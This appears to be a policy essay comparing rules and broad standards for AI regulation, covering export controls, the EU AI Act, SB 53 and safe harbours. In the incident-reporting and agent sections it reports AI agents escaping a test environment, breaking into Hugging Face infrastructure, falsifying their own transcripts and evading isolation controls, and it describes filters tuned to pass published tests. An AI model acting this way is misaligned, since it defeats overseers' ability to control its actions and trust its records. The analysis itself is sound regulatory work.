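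Banks also respond to a simple limit once it binds. The leverage ratio requires $3 billion of capital for $100 billion of assets, whether those are government bonds or risky business loans, so a bank at the limit can earn more by swapping bonds for risky loans. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) found that European banks bound by the ratio took more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it. This result supports using a simple limit alongside the detailed one more than using a simple limit alone.

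Haldane and Madouros estimated that a large bank needed more than 200 million calculations to work out its capital, up from fewer than ten a generation earlier. Computers had already made that many calculations practical, but they could not make the formula's weights correct. A detailed formula for the danger of AI models would be even more likely to have the wrong weights, because regulators have records of many failed banks and none of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

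### When legal work is a contest

Banks and chipmakers were trying to satisfy the text of a rule, but a firm in a dispute is also trying to do better than an opponent, so cheaper legal work may not save it any money. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, distinguish what lawyers produce, such as briefs, from what clients want, such as a dismissed lawsuit. If the result depends on having a better brief than the other side, both sides will respond to cheaper briefs by writing more of them. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend heavily on the institutions that adopt it.

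In a simple model, AI can make legal filings cheaper without reducing what either side spends. Suppose a firm and a regulator dispute a $20 million fine, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. This is a version of a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock analysed. If a page costs each side $1,000, each does best by filing 5,000 pages and spending $5 million. If AI cuts the cost to $100 a page, each files 50,000 pages and still spends $5 million. Each side's chance of winning stays at 50%, and the judge has ten times as much to read.

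If only the firm has the cheaper tool, it files about 16,500 pages and the regulator about 1,650. Both spend less than before, about $1.65 million each, but the firm wins 91% of the time. An agency that is slow to adopt AI could therefore see its legal bills fall while it loses most of its cases. Real judges do not count pages, so the figures exaggerate the effect, but the model shows why each side feels it has to keep up with the other.

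The historical evidence is suggestive. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a stage called discovery. Software made documents much easier to search, but the number of documents also grew greatly. To raise the other side's costs, some lawyers asked for too much, and others buried useful pages among thousands of useless ones. One trade association estimated that parties produced more than a thousand pages for each page used at trial. Large companies' average costs in big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too thin to show that digital documents caused this increase.

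Much regulatory work is not a contest. A developer reporting a safety incident isn't competing with anyone, so automation could save it real money. Firms do enter a contest when they dispute whether a model is in a regulated category, whether an exemption applies or how large a fine should be. Attempts to avoid regulation also end up in these disputes.

Etherington (2026) writes in *The "Inequality of Arms" Problem* that a number of regulators report a marked increase in long submissions written with AI, both from people who complain and from the professionals they complain about. Some submissions misquote legislation or cite authorities that do not exist, and staff have to check them. Agencies still have a legal duty to consider each submission fairly, so a person can produce in minutes what an official needs hours to answer. Etherington, a lawyer who advises regulators, gives no counts,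 and the examples concern complaints, not AI developers.

Rulemaking could come under the same pressure. BIS received 43 relevant comments on its 2022 chip controls, covering 78 topics, and could answer them topic by topic. It would struggle to do that with 43,000. Officials can use a model to group the comments and remove repetition, but someone must still decide whether a new argument is right, and a bad summary could leave out a comment that identifies a real flaw.

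### What each side has in its favour

Officials write the rules, set the dates and can choose who decides disputes. Their most useful advantage over firms trying to avoid the law may be the power to require permission in advance. A firm that can act until somebody stops it can try a hundred schemes and profit from the one that works. Under a licensing system, it has to get each scheme approved first and earns nothing from it while waiting. Licensing takes staff, however. BIS expected its January 2026 change to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year, while a similar system for every company that uses AI would bring many thousands.

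BIS also benefited from being able to act quickly. US law lets it put export controls into effect without first publishing a draft, and the November 2026 regulation applied from the day of publication, with comments to follow. BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay before the original controls would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Most agencies do not have this power, and using it has drawbacks. A commenter on the 2022 controls said that BIS staff had not seemed ready to explain their own regulation. Morrison Foerster describes as contestable some of the agency's November 2026 statements about whether earlier data-centre deals were lawful.

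Firms are usually faster than regulators. Nvidia announced the H20 about a month after the October 2023 controls, and the government took around a year and a half to require a licence for it. Firms also know more about their own products. BIS tried to reduce that advantage in January 2026 by requiring an independent American laboratory to test samples of each shipment. A law on AI models could require similar testing, but a laboratory can measure a chip's speed much more reliably than a model's danger.

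Firms can also lobby to change the rules, so a company with enough influence may not need a loophole. The January 2026 easing followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne.

AI adds to some of these advantages more than others. It lets firms make many more attempts at avoidance. It could help officials just as much to find weak points before a law takes effect, but they still need authority to act on what they find, and a legislature may take two years to pass an amendment that a model drafted in an afternoon. Officials probably have the advantage where a few firms need permission before they act, while firms probably have it where thousands of them can rearrange their paperwork first and defend the change later.

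### Law that only machines can read

Even if regulators and firms stay evenly matched, the law could become too complex for any person to follow. Ohm, who welcomes nearly free compliance, warns that it could encourage "byzantine" exchanges between the two, with more room for arbitrage and fraud. On this view, machines' ability to handle complexity does not justify adding more.

A fair reply is that few people read the law now. Most taxpayers have never opened the tax code, and the chip controls were never meant for the general public. People rely on experts, and AI could explain the law to many who cannot afford one. The exporter who cancels legitimate sales out of caution would be better off with a long regulation and a good model to explain it than with the regulation alone.

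However, experts can read the text and disagree with one another in public. If no person could work through a law, nobody could tell whether a machine had misread it except by asking another machine, which might share the mistake. Legislators would be voting on summaries. A penalized firm could not show a court where the reasoning went wrong, and officials could not be sure that the law still did what they intended after many amendments.

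So the useful limit is on how much a person must read to check a single decision, rather than on total length. A long table can meet this limit if each firm needs only one row. The December 2024 chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, run to 46,585 words, which a person could read in about four hours. But they amend eleven parts of the export regulations, and nobody can apply the changes without also reading those parts.

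### Remedies

A legislature could cap the length of a law, but drafters would probably move the detail into guidance, as BIS already does in some of its answers to common questions. Limits on what the parties submit are more promising. In the contest over the $20 million fine, a cap of 1,000 pages would cut each side's spending from $5 million to $100,000 at the AI price and leave each side's chance of winning at 50%. Etherington suggests templates and reasonable page limits, and adds that regulators need not answer every point in a long submission. A cap could hurt a party with a complicated but honest case, so officials would need to allow exceptions, which firms would then argue about.

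A simple limit can serve as a backstop to detailed rules, as the leverage ratio does in banking. Even if a bank's lawyers or models find a flaw in the risk weights, the bank must still meet the 3% minimum. An AI law could similarly combine detailed duties with a flat obligation for any developer that spends more than a certain amount on computing, however it classifies its models. The backstop has to measure something that is hard to disguise, and lawmakers have to resist adding exceptions to it. Otherwise, avoidance will make the backstop more complex too.

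The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for 18 months after the government said it would not enforce it, and firms were unsure which parts still mattered. An automatic expiry date would have settled the question sooner, and would force officials to justify each old patch before renewing it. But firms can also wait for the date or lobby to block renewal, so expiry dates suit patches aimed at a particular workaround better than the main duty, whose sudden end could leave a serious danger unregulated.

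**Faster amendment.** Quick changes make each workaround less profitable because the firm has less time to recover what it spent on it. They also give honest firms less time to adapt, and speed alone doesn't stop the text from growing. Officials can limit the growth by replacing a failed condition instead of adding to it, as BIS did when it dropped the link-speed limit. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes another option for chips, a sliding scale that moves with technology. For example, the law could set the limit at a fixed fraction of the performance of the best chip on sale in the United States. Chipmakers would still design products to fit just under the limit, but it would move each year without any added text.

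## Which form suits which part of AI regulation?

An AI law contains many requirements, and lawmakers can choose a different form for each. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a method for choosing. They place every requirement on a scale from broad standards, which they call high-level principles, to specific rules. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is near the standards end, and a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol is near the rules end.

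### Eight questions about a requirement

Four of the questions affect how specific a requirement should be. Policymakers ask how well experts understand the risk and whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it. If nobody knows what would reduce it, a precise rule will probably be ineffective or needlessly expensive. Policymakers also ask how much firms need legal certainty, since a greater need favours a rule. Finally, they ask how far firms' interests differ from the public's. Where they differ widely, officials need either a rule or close supervision, because firms will interpret a broad command to suit themselves.

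The answers to the other four questions determine whether the legislature, a regulator or a technical standards body should supply the details. Policymakers ask who has the expertise, who can easily update the text, whose interests fit the law's aim, and whether those who delegate the work can supervise those who do it. A body dominated by industry may know the subject best but still prefer loose wording.

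Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023:

| Practice | How specific the law should be | Who should supply the details |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities | Broad | Developers, under supervision |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Broad | Developers, under supervision |
| Reporting information about models | Specific | Regulators |
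| Security controls | In between | Regulators and technical standards bodies, helped by national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, broader for flaws in models | Regulators for software, with more left to technical standards bodies and developers for models |
| Labels that identify AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Technical standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
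| Research on AI risks | Broad | Government institutes for the topics, researchers for the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Broad | Technical standards bodies for the goals, developers for the techniques |
| Checks on training data | Broad | Mostly developers |

Most requirements that can already be specific oblige firms to provide information or borrow from older fields, such as software companies' rewards for reporting bugs. The researchers placed the requirements using their own judgment in 2024, and they call the method a coarse tool.

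They advise governments to begin with broad duties, such as keeping the risk from frontier systems at an acceptable level, and to add rules as best practices emerge. Meanwhile, regulators should supervise developers closely, perhaps by stationing staff permanently in the developers' offices, and build up expertise quickly.

This advice depends on regulators being able to judge a developer's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. That is plausible, because an official who could not design a testing protocol might still notice that a developer had never tested its model with web access. Machine interpretation should help, because a model can search a long safety report for gaps and contradictions, although it cannot verify that the tests took place as described.

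Regulation does not always move from broad duties to rules. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Those regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry.

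### Faster drafting and slower knowledge

AI may shorten the path from principles to rules only a little, because it speeds up drafting more than it speeds up learning what a rule should contain. Suppose a new safety rule takes 36 months, with 24 spent learning which safeguards work, six consulting and voting, and six drafting. If AI cuts the drafting time by 90%, the total falls only to about 31 months. If AI agents also ran safety experiments and halved the learning time, the total would fall to about 19 months. Halving the learning time is realistic for questions that experiments can answer, such as whether a filter stops known attacks, but less realistic for questions about how criminals will use a model once they have had it for a year.

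Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI have been delayed even though language models that could draft text were available throughout. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* attributes such delays to underfunded standards bodies, industry participants who prefer loose wording, and a shortage of people who understand both engineering and law. AI might ease the shortage by translating between engineers and lawyers, but it would do little about the other two problems.

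Easier drafting could also tempt governments to write rules too early. Dickinson warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs. In 2023, a rule requiring developers to train their models with human feedback would have looked sensible, since that was the usual way to make models refuse harmful requests. By 2024, as Schuett and colleagues note, research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. A developer bound by the rule would have had less reason to try this newer method.

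### How the EU AI Act combines the forms

The AI Act uses almost the whole range from rules to standards. Its 10^25 threshold is a rule, and the duties it triggers are broad standards. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, adds detail to those duties. For example, it gives signatories two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the type of harm.

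Technical standards are supposed to be even more precise. Once the EU has published a standard in its official journal, officials presume that a firm following it has met the matching duty. This "presumption of conformity" is effectively a safe harbour.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describe how far each part had got:

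| Part of the Act | Form | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on nine practices | Some precise, some broad | Eight apply since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, since December 2026 |
| 10^25 threshold | Rule | Applies since August 2025 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | Standards | Apply since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
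| Code of practice | Voluntary detail | In use, but gives no presumption of conformity |
| Technical standards for general-purpose models | Precise specifications | The Commission has not yet requested any |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Mostly standards | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | Precise specifications | One published, in October 2026, on quality management |

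The Digital Omnibus on AI made the postponements and added the ninth ban. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026. The missing technical standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gave itself more time. That criticism is fair for the postponements, because moving a deadline does not clarify how accurate a firm's system has to be.

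Companies are filling gaps in the rules themselves. A supplier that must document "appropriate" accuracy has to decide what is appropriate, and Just Security expects the first courts and regulators that consider the question to rely on what suppliers wrote. Just Security proposes testing any AI rule by asking whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices.

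In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag suspicious claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. There was no published acceptable error rate that could have forced an earlier correction.

For general-purpose models, the code of practice gives signatories part of the benefit of a safe harbour, but without a legal guarantee. The Commission has indicated that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and that they can expect "increased trust".

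A bill can also lose support if it leaves the details until later. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined its main terms broadly and left the substance to later regulations. It died in 2025 after critics objected that they could not evaluate a law whose requirements did not exist yet. Governments that follow Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with broad duties may face the same objection.

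### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, and make little use of broad safety duties or detailed codes. A framework works like a rule because its content is fixed before a release, but the company chooses that content. A developer that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk.

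| | Which developers or models | Main command | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Mostly the developer |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | Mostly the developer |
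| Senate draft, September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | The government, subject to review by federal courts |

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It forbade the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard much like reasonable care. The governor and legislature dropped that ban when they agreed on the final text.

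Federal lawmakers have moved towards a broad standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on negotiations between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

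If the Senate's version became law, the US would replace companies' public promises with a stronger duty. Anyone can compare a company's conduct with its promises, but the meaning of the duty would depend on officials. Which approach is better depends heavily on whether the government hires people who can evaluate an AI model.

### Whom the law covers

Deciding which companies a law covers is the clearest case for a rule. Thousands of companies need to know whether a law on frontier models applies to them, and nearly all need only a quick "no". Machine interpretation hardly matters here, because comparing a number with a threshold was already easy. But the threshold becomes outdated in two ways.

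As training methods improve, a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, enough to reach the Californian threshold, an equally capable model would take about 3 × 10^25 a year from now and about 10^25 after two years. Soon after that, such a model would fall below the European threshold as well.

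Cheaper computing makes the same threshold over-inclusive. If a training run of 10^25 operations costs $20 million and prices halve every two years, it will cost $5 million in four years. Many more companies could then exceed the threshold with models that are ordinary for their time. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models but also more of the ordinary ones, and raising it would cover fewer of both.

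The Institute for Law & AI expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to surpass today's frontier soon. In recommendations published alongside its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, it suggests partly solving this for incident reports by attaching the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A company that qualified as a frontier developer would then report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including unreleased ones.

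This makes the rule last longer, because a company cannot avoid it by training a smaller model. The rule would still miss a new company that had never trained a large model, and a developer might move its smaller models into a separate company unless the law counted affiliates together. Officials therefore also need a power like the European Commission's to apply the rule to a model below the threshold.

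### Incident reporting

A company that discovers a possible incident has only days to decide whether to report it, and it has reasons to keep quiet. Both facts favour a rule. Schuett and colleagues place reporting near the specific end of their scale because governments largely know what information they want.

Drafting the rule well is harder, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the European regulator, but it is doubtful that the wording of the AI Act required this. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects, and the incident damaged none.

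The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice stretch the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches. That reading fits the purpose of the duty, but it does not bind companies. LawAI suspects the uncertainty may help explain why OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded the software package registry RubyGems with hundreds of entries.

SB 53 has a similar flaw. A developer must report the theft of model weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. When a model deceives its developer, the developer must report it only if it judges that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI would replace these conditions with observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows. State officials could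 add categories by regulation.

Machine interpretation makes such a list less work to apply, because software can check millions of log entries against it and draft the reports. The software could also produce too many reports. If 15 developers each sent 20 a week, officials would receive 15,600 a year and might not read the important ones.

A monitoring system can also work only from records. Some of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts. LawAI therefore adds two standards to its list, a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and a duty to report anything else the developer itself believes is important to public safety. The second standard creates little uncertainty, because the developer knows what it believes.

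### Risk assessment

A broad standard is the better form for regulating a developer's decision about whether an AI model is safe to release. That question comes up rarely and changes with every AI model, so in the cost model a detailed code would seldom be worth writing. Schuett and colleagues add that the developer usually knows more than anyone who could write the code.

Just Security's test exposes the weakness of that form. If a developer chooses the risks, the tests and the pass mark, an official has nothing independent to compare them with. Lawmakers can reduce the problem with procedural rules. They could require every developer to test before release, give outside evaluators access for at least 30 days, and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. None of these rules requires officials to know in advance which safeguards will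 work.

Machine interpretation probably helps regulators more than developers with safety cases. An agency with ten specialists could have a model check every claim in a safety case against the attached test results, and leave the specialists to judge the claims that matter most. But although the best models in AIReg-Bench matched expert opinion on invented documents, this does not show that they can recognize a dangerous flaw the experts have not thought of.

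If the same few models write and review safety cases, those cases may also share omissions. Regulators could counter this by asking outside teams to look for risks before they see the developer's analysis.

### Security

Protecting model weights from theft involves both routine and novel work. Every developer has to control who can copy the weights, keep records of access and install security updates. These tasks recur daily, and experts in ordinary computer security have worked out how to do most of them. Precise rules suit the routine work, and national security specialists can help write them.

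Automated compliance is likely to work better for rules on access to model weights than anywhere else in AI regulation, because computers already hold the relevant facts. A program can compare the list of accounts that can reach the weights with the list of people who need access, and raise an alarm within minutes, without anyone having to interpret a document. A regulator could write these rules directly as code once it had settled details such as how long an employee who changes jobs may keep an account.

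A developer could pass every check and still have its model weights stolen. Attackers can read published rules and look for what they omit, and researchers are still working out which attacks are specific to AI. A bribed employee with a legitimate account would not trigger the alarm in the example. The law therefore needs to add to the precise minimum a broad duty to take security measures that match the value of what the developer is protecting. The regulator could also share some details only with the few companies that need them, although secret rules are harder for the public and the courts to examine.

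### The conduct of AI agents

General law requires no new drafting. Dickinson's position that fraud is fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses is persuasive when a person directs an AI agent to cheat a customer.

This argument is less persuasive when nobody intended the harm. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes unauthorized access to computers. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case for applying it to AI agents that break into other companies' systems during tests, but courts would first have to resolve hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers and deployers who recklessly cause such access. Recklessness is a standard, so this would keep the flexibility of general law without requiring proof that the AI itself had criminal intent.

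A strict rule against any unauthorized access would be simpler but over-inclusive, because it would also cover an agent that followed a mistyped link into a private folder. A company can escape a recklessness standard, however, by taking care not to learn what its agents do. A few precise duties would make that harder, such as keeping logs of each agent's actions, attaching an identifier that shows who operates it, and maintaining a working way to stop it. The same duties apply to every deployment, and software can check whether they are met. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought there were no established best practices for agent identifiers, so the first version of the identifier duty may have to be fairly general.

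Machine interpretation also lets an agent check, at almost no cost, whether a planned act is legal. This helps prevent honest mistakes. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident got round controls designed to isolate them, so a law that relies on agents to interpret their own duties would fail in the most important cases. The law therefore has to impose the duties on the companies that build and run agents.

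### A hybrid of duty, safe harbour and anti-avoidance rule

Lawmakers can also combine forms within a single requirement. For example, a hybrid rule on misuse could begin with a broad, binding duty for developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from giving substantial help to people who want to cause mass deaths.

The regulator then publishes a safe harbour as a file that compliance software can read, and updates it every month. A developer that passes the checks in the current file enjoys a presumption that it has taken reasonable care. The file might contain four checks:

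- the model's filters block at least 99% of the attacks in a published test set;
- the developer closes any publicly known way round the filters within seven days;
- the developer verifies the identity of customers who use the model for advanced biology;
- the developer keeps records of suspicious requests for a year.

Each version stays valid for two months after the next one appears, so that developers have time to adapt. A developer can still use a better safeguard that is not in the file and defend it under the broad duty. Unlike a law with an automatability trigger, this law binds from the first day, and only the safe harbour depends on the tools being ready.

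Updating the file matters because safe harbours and guidance tend to outlast the technology they describe. American employers still rely on federal guidelines from 1978 to show that a hiring test does not discriminate. Those guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil tests, and Just Security points out that no one has written an equivalent for AI hiring tools.

The last part is an anti-avoidance rule, which lets the regulator withdraw the presumption from a developer whose arrangements pass the checks without making the model safer. Suppose a developer tunes its filters to the published test set, and they block 995 of its 1,000 attacks but only 700 of 1,000 unpublished attacks tried by the regulator. The developer has met the file's literal requirements. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly met emissions limits only while their software detected an official test.

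Another developer might score 992 on the published attacks and 960 on the others. Some drop is normal, so this developer should keep its protection. The regulator should leave the boundary between a normal drop and avoidance as a standard and publish examples on either side of it, because developers would aim just under any fixed limit, such as a gap of 99 attacks if the limit were 100.

An open-ended power like this can apply more widely than expected. In 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from part of its supply chain after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of its Claude model. The statute covers people who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and a federal appeals court accepted that openly disclosed limits could count as manipulation, although it found no bad motive. LawAI argues that on this reading nearly any deliberate design choice could count.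 Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. An anti-avoidance rule for AI safety should therefore specify what effect officials must prove and let developers appeal quickly.

The strongest objection to the hybrid comes from Schuett and colleagues' own reasoning. To write a precise safe harbour, regulators need to know which safeguards are adequate, and a broad duty was justified because they lacked that knowledge. If they still lack it, the file gives developers legal protection for following guesses. Suppose a new type of attack would get past every filter on the market and is in neither the published test set nor the regulator's private one. A developer would have some reason to look for it under the broad duty alone, but less under the hybrid, because a developer that passes the checks and releases the model keeps its protection even if the attack succeeds. The anti-avoidance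 rule does not help, because the developer has not avoided anything.

Lawmakers could let the presumption lapse if the developer knew, or should have known, about a danger that the file did not address. That would restore the incentive to look for dangers, but "should have known" is itself a standard, so the developer would again be unsure how a court would rule. Lawmakers could instead limit the safe harbour to matters that experts understand well, such as access controls and the format of incident reports, and exclude the decision to release a model. The hybrid would then save developers much routine legal work but would not reduce their largest legal risk.
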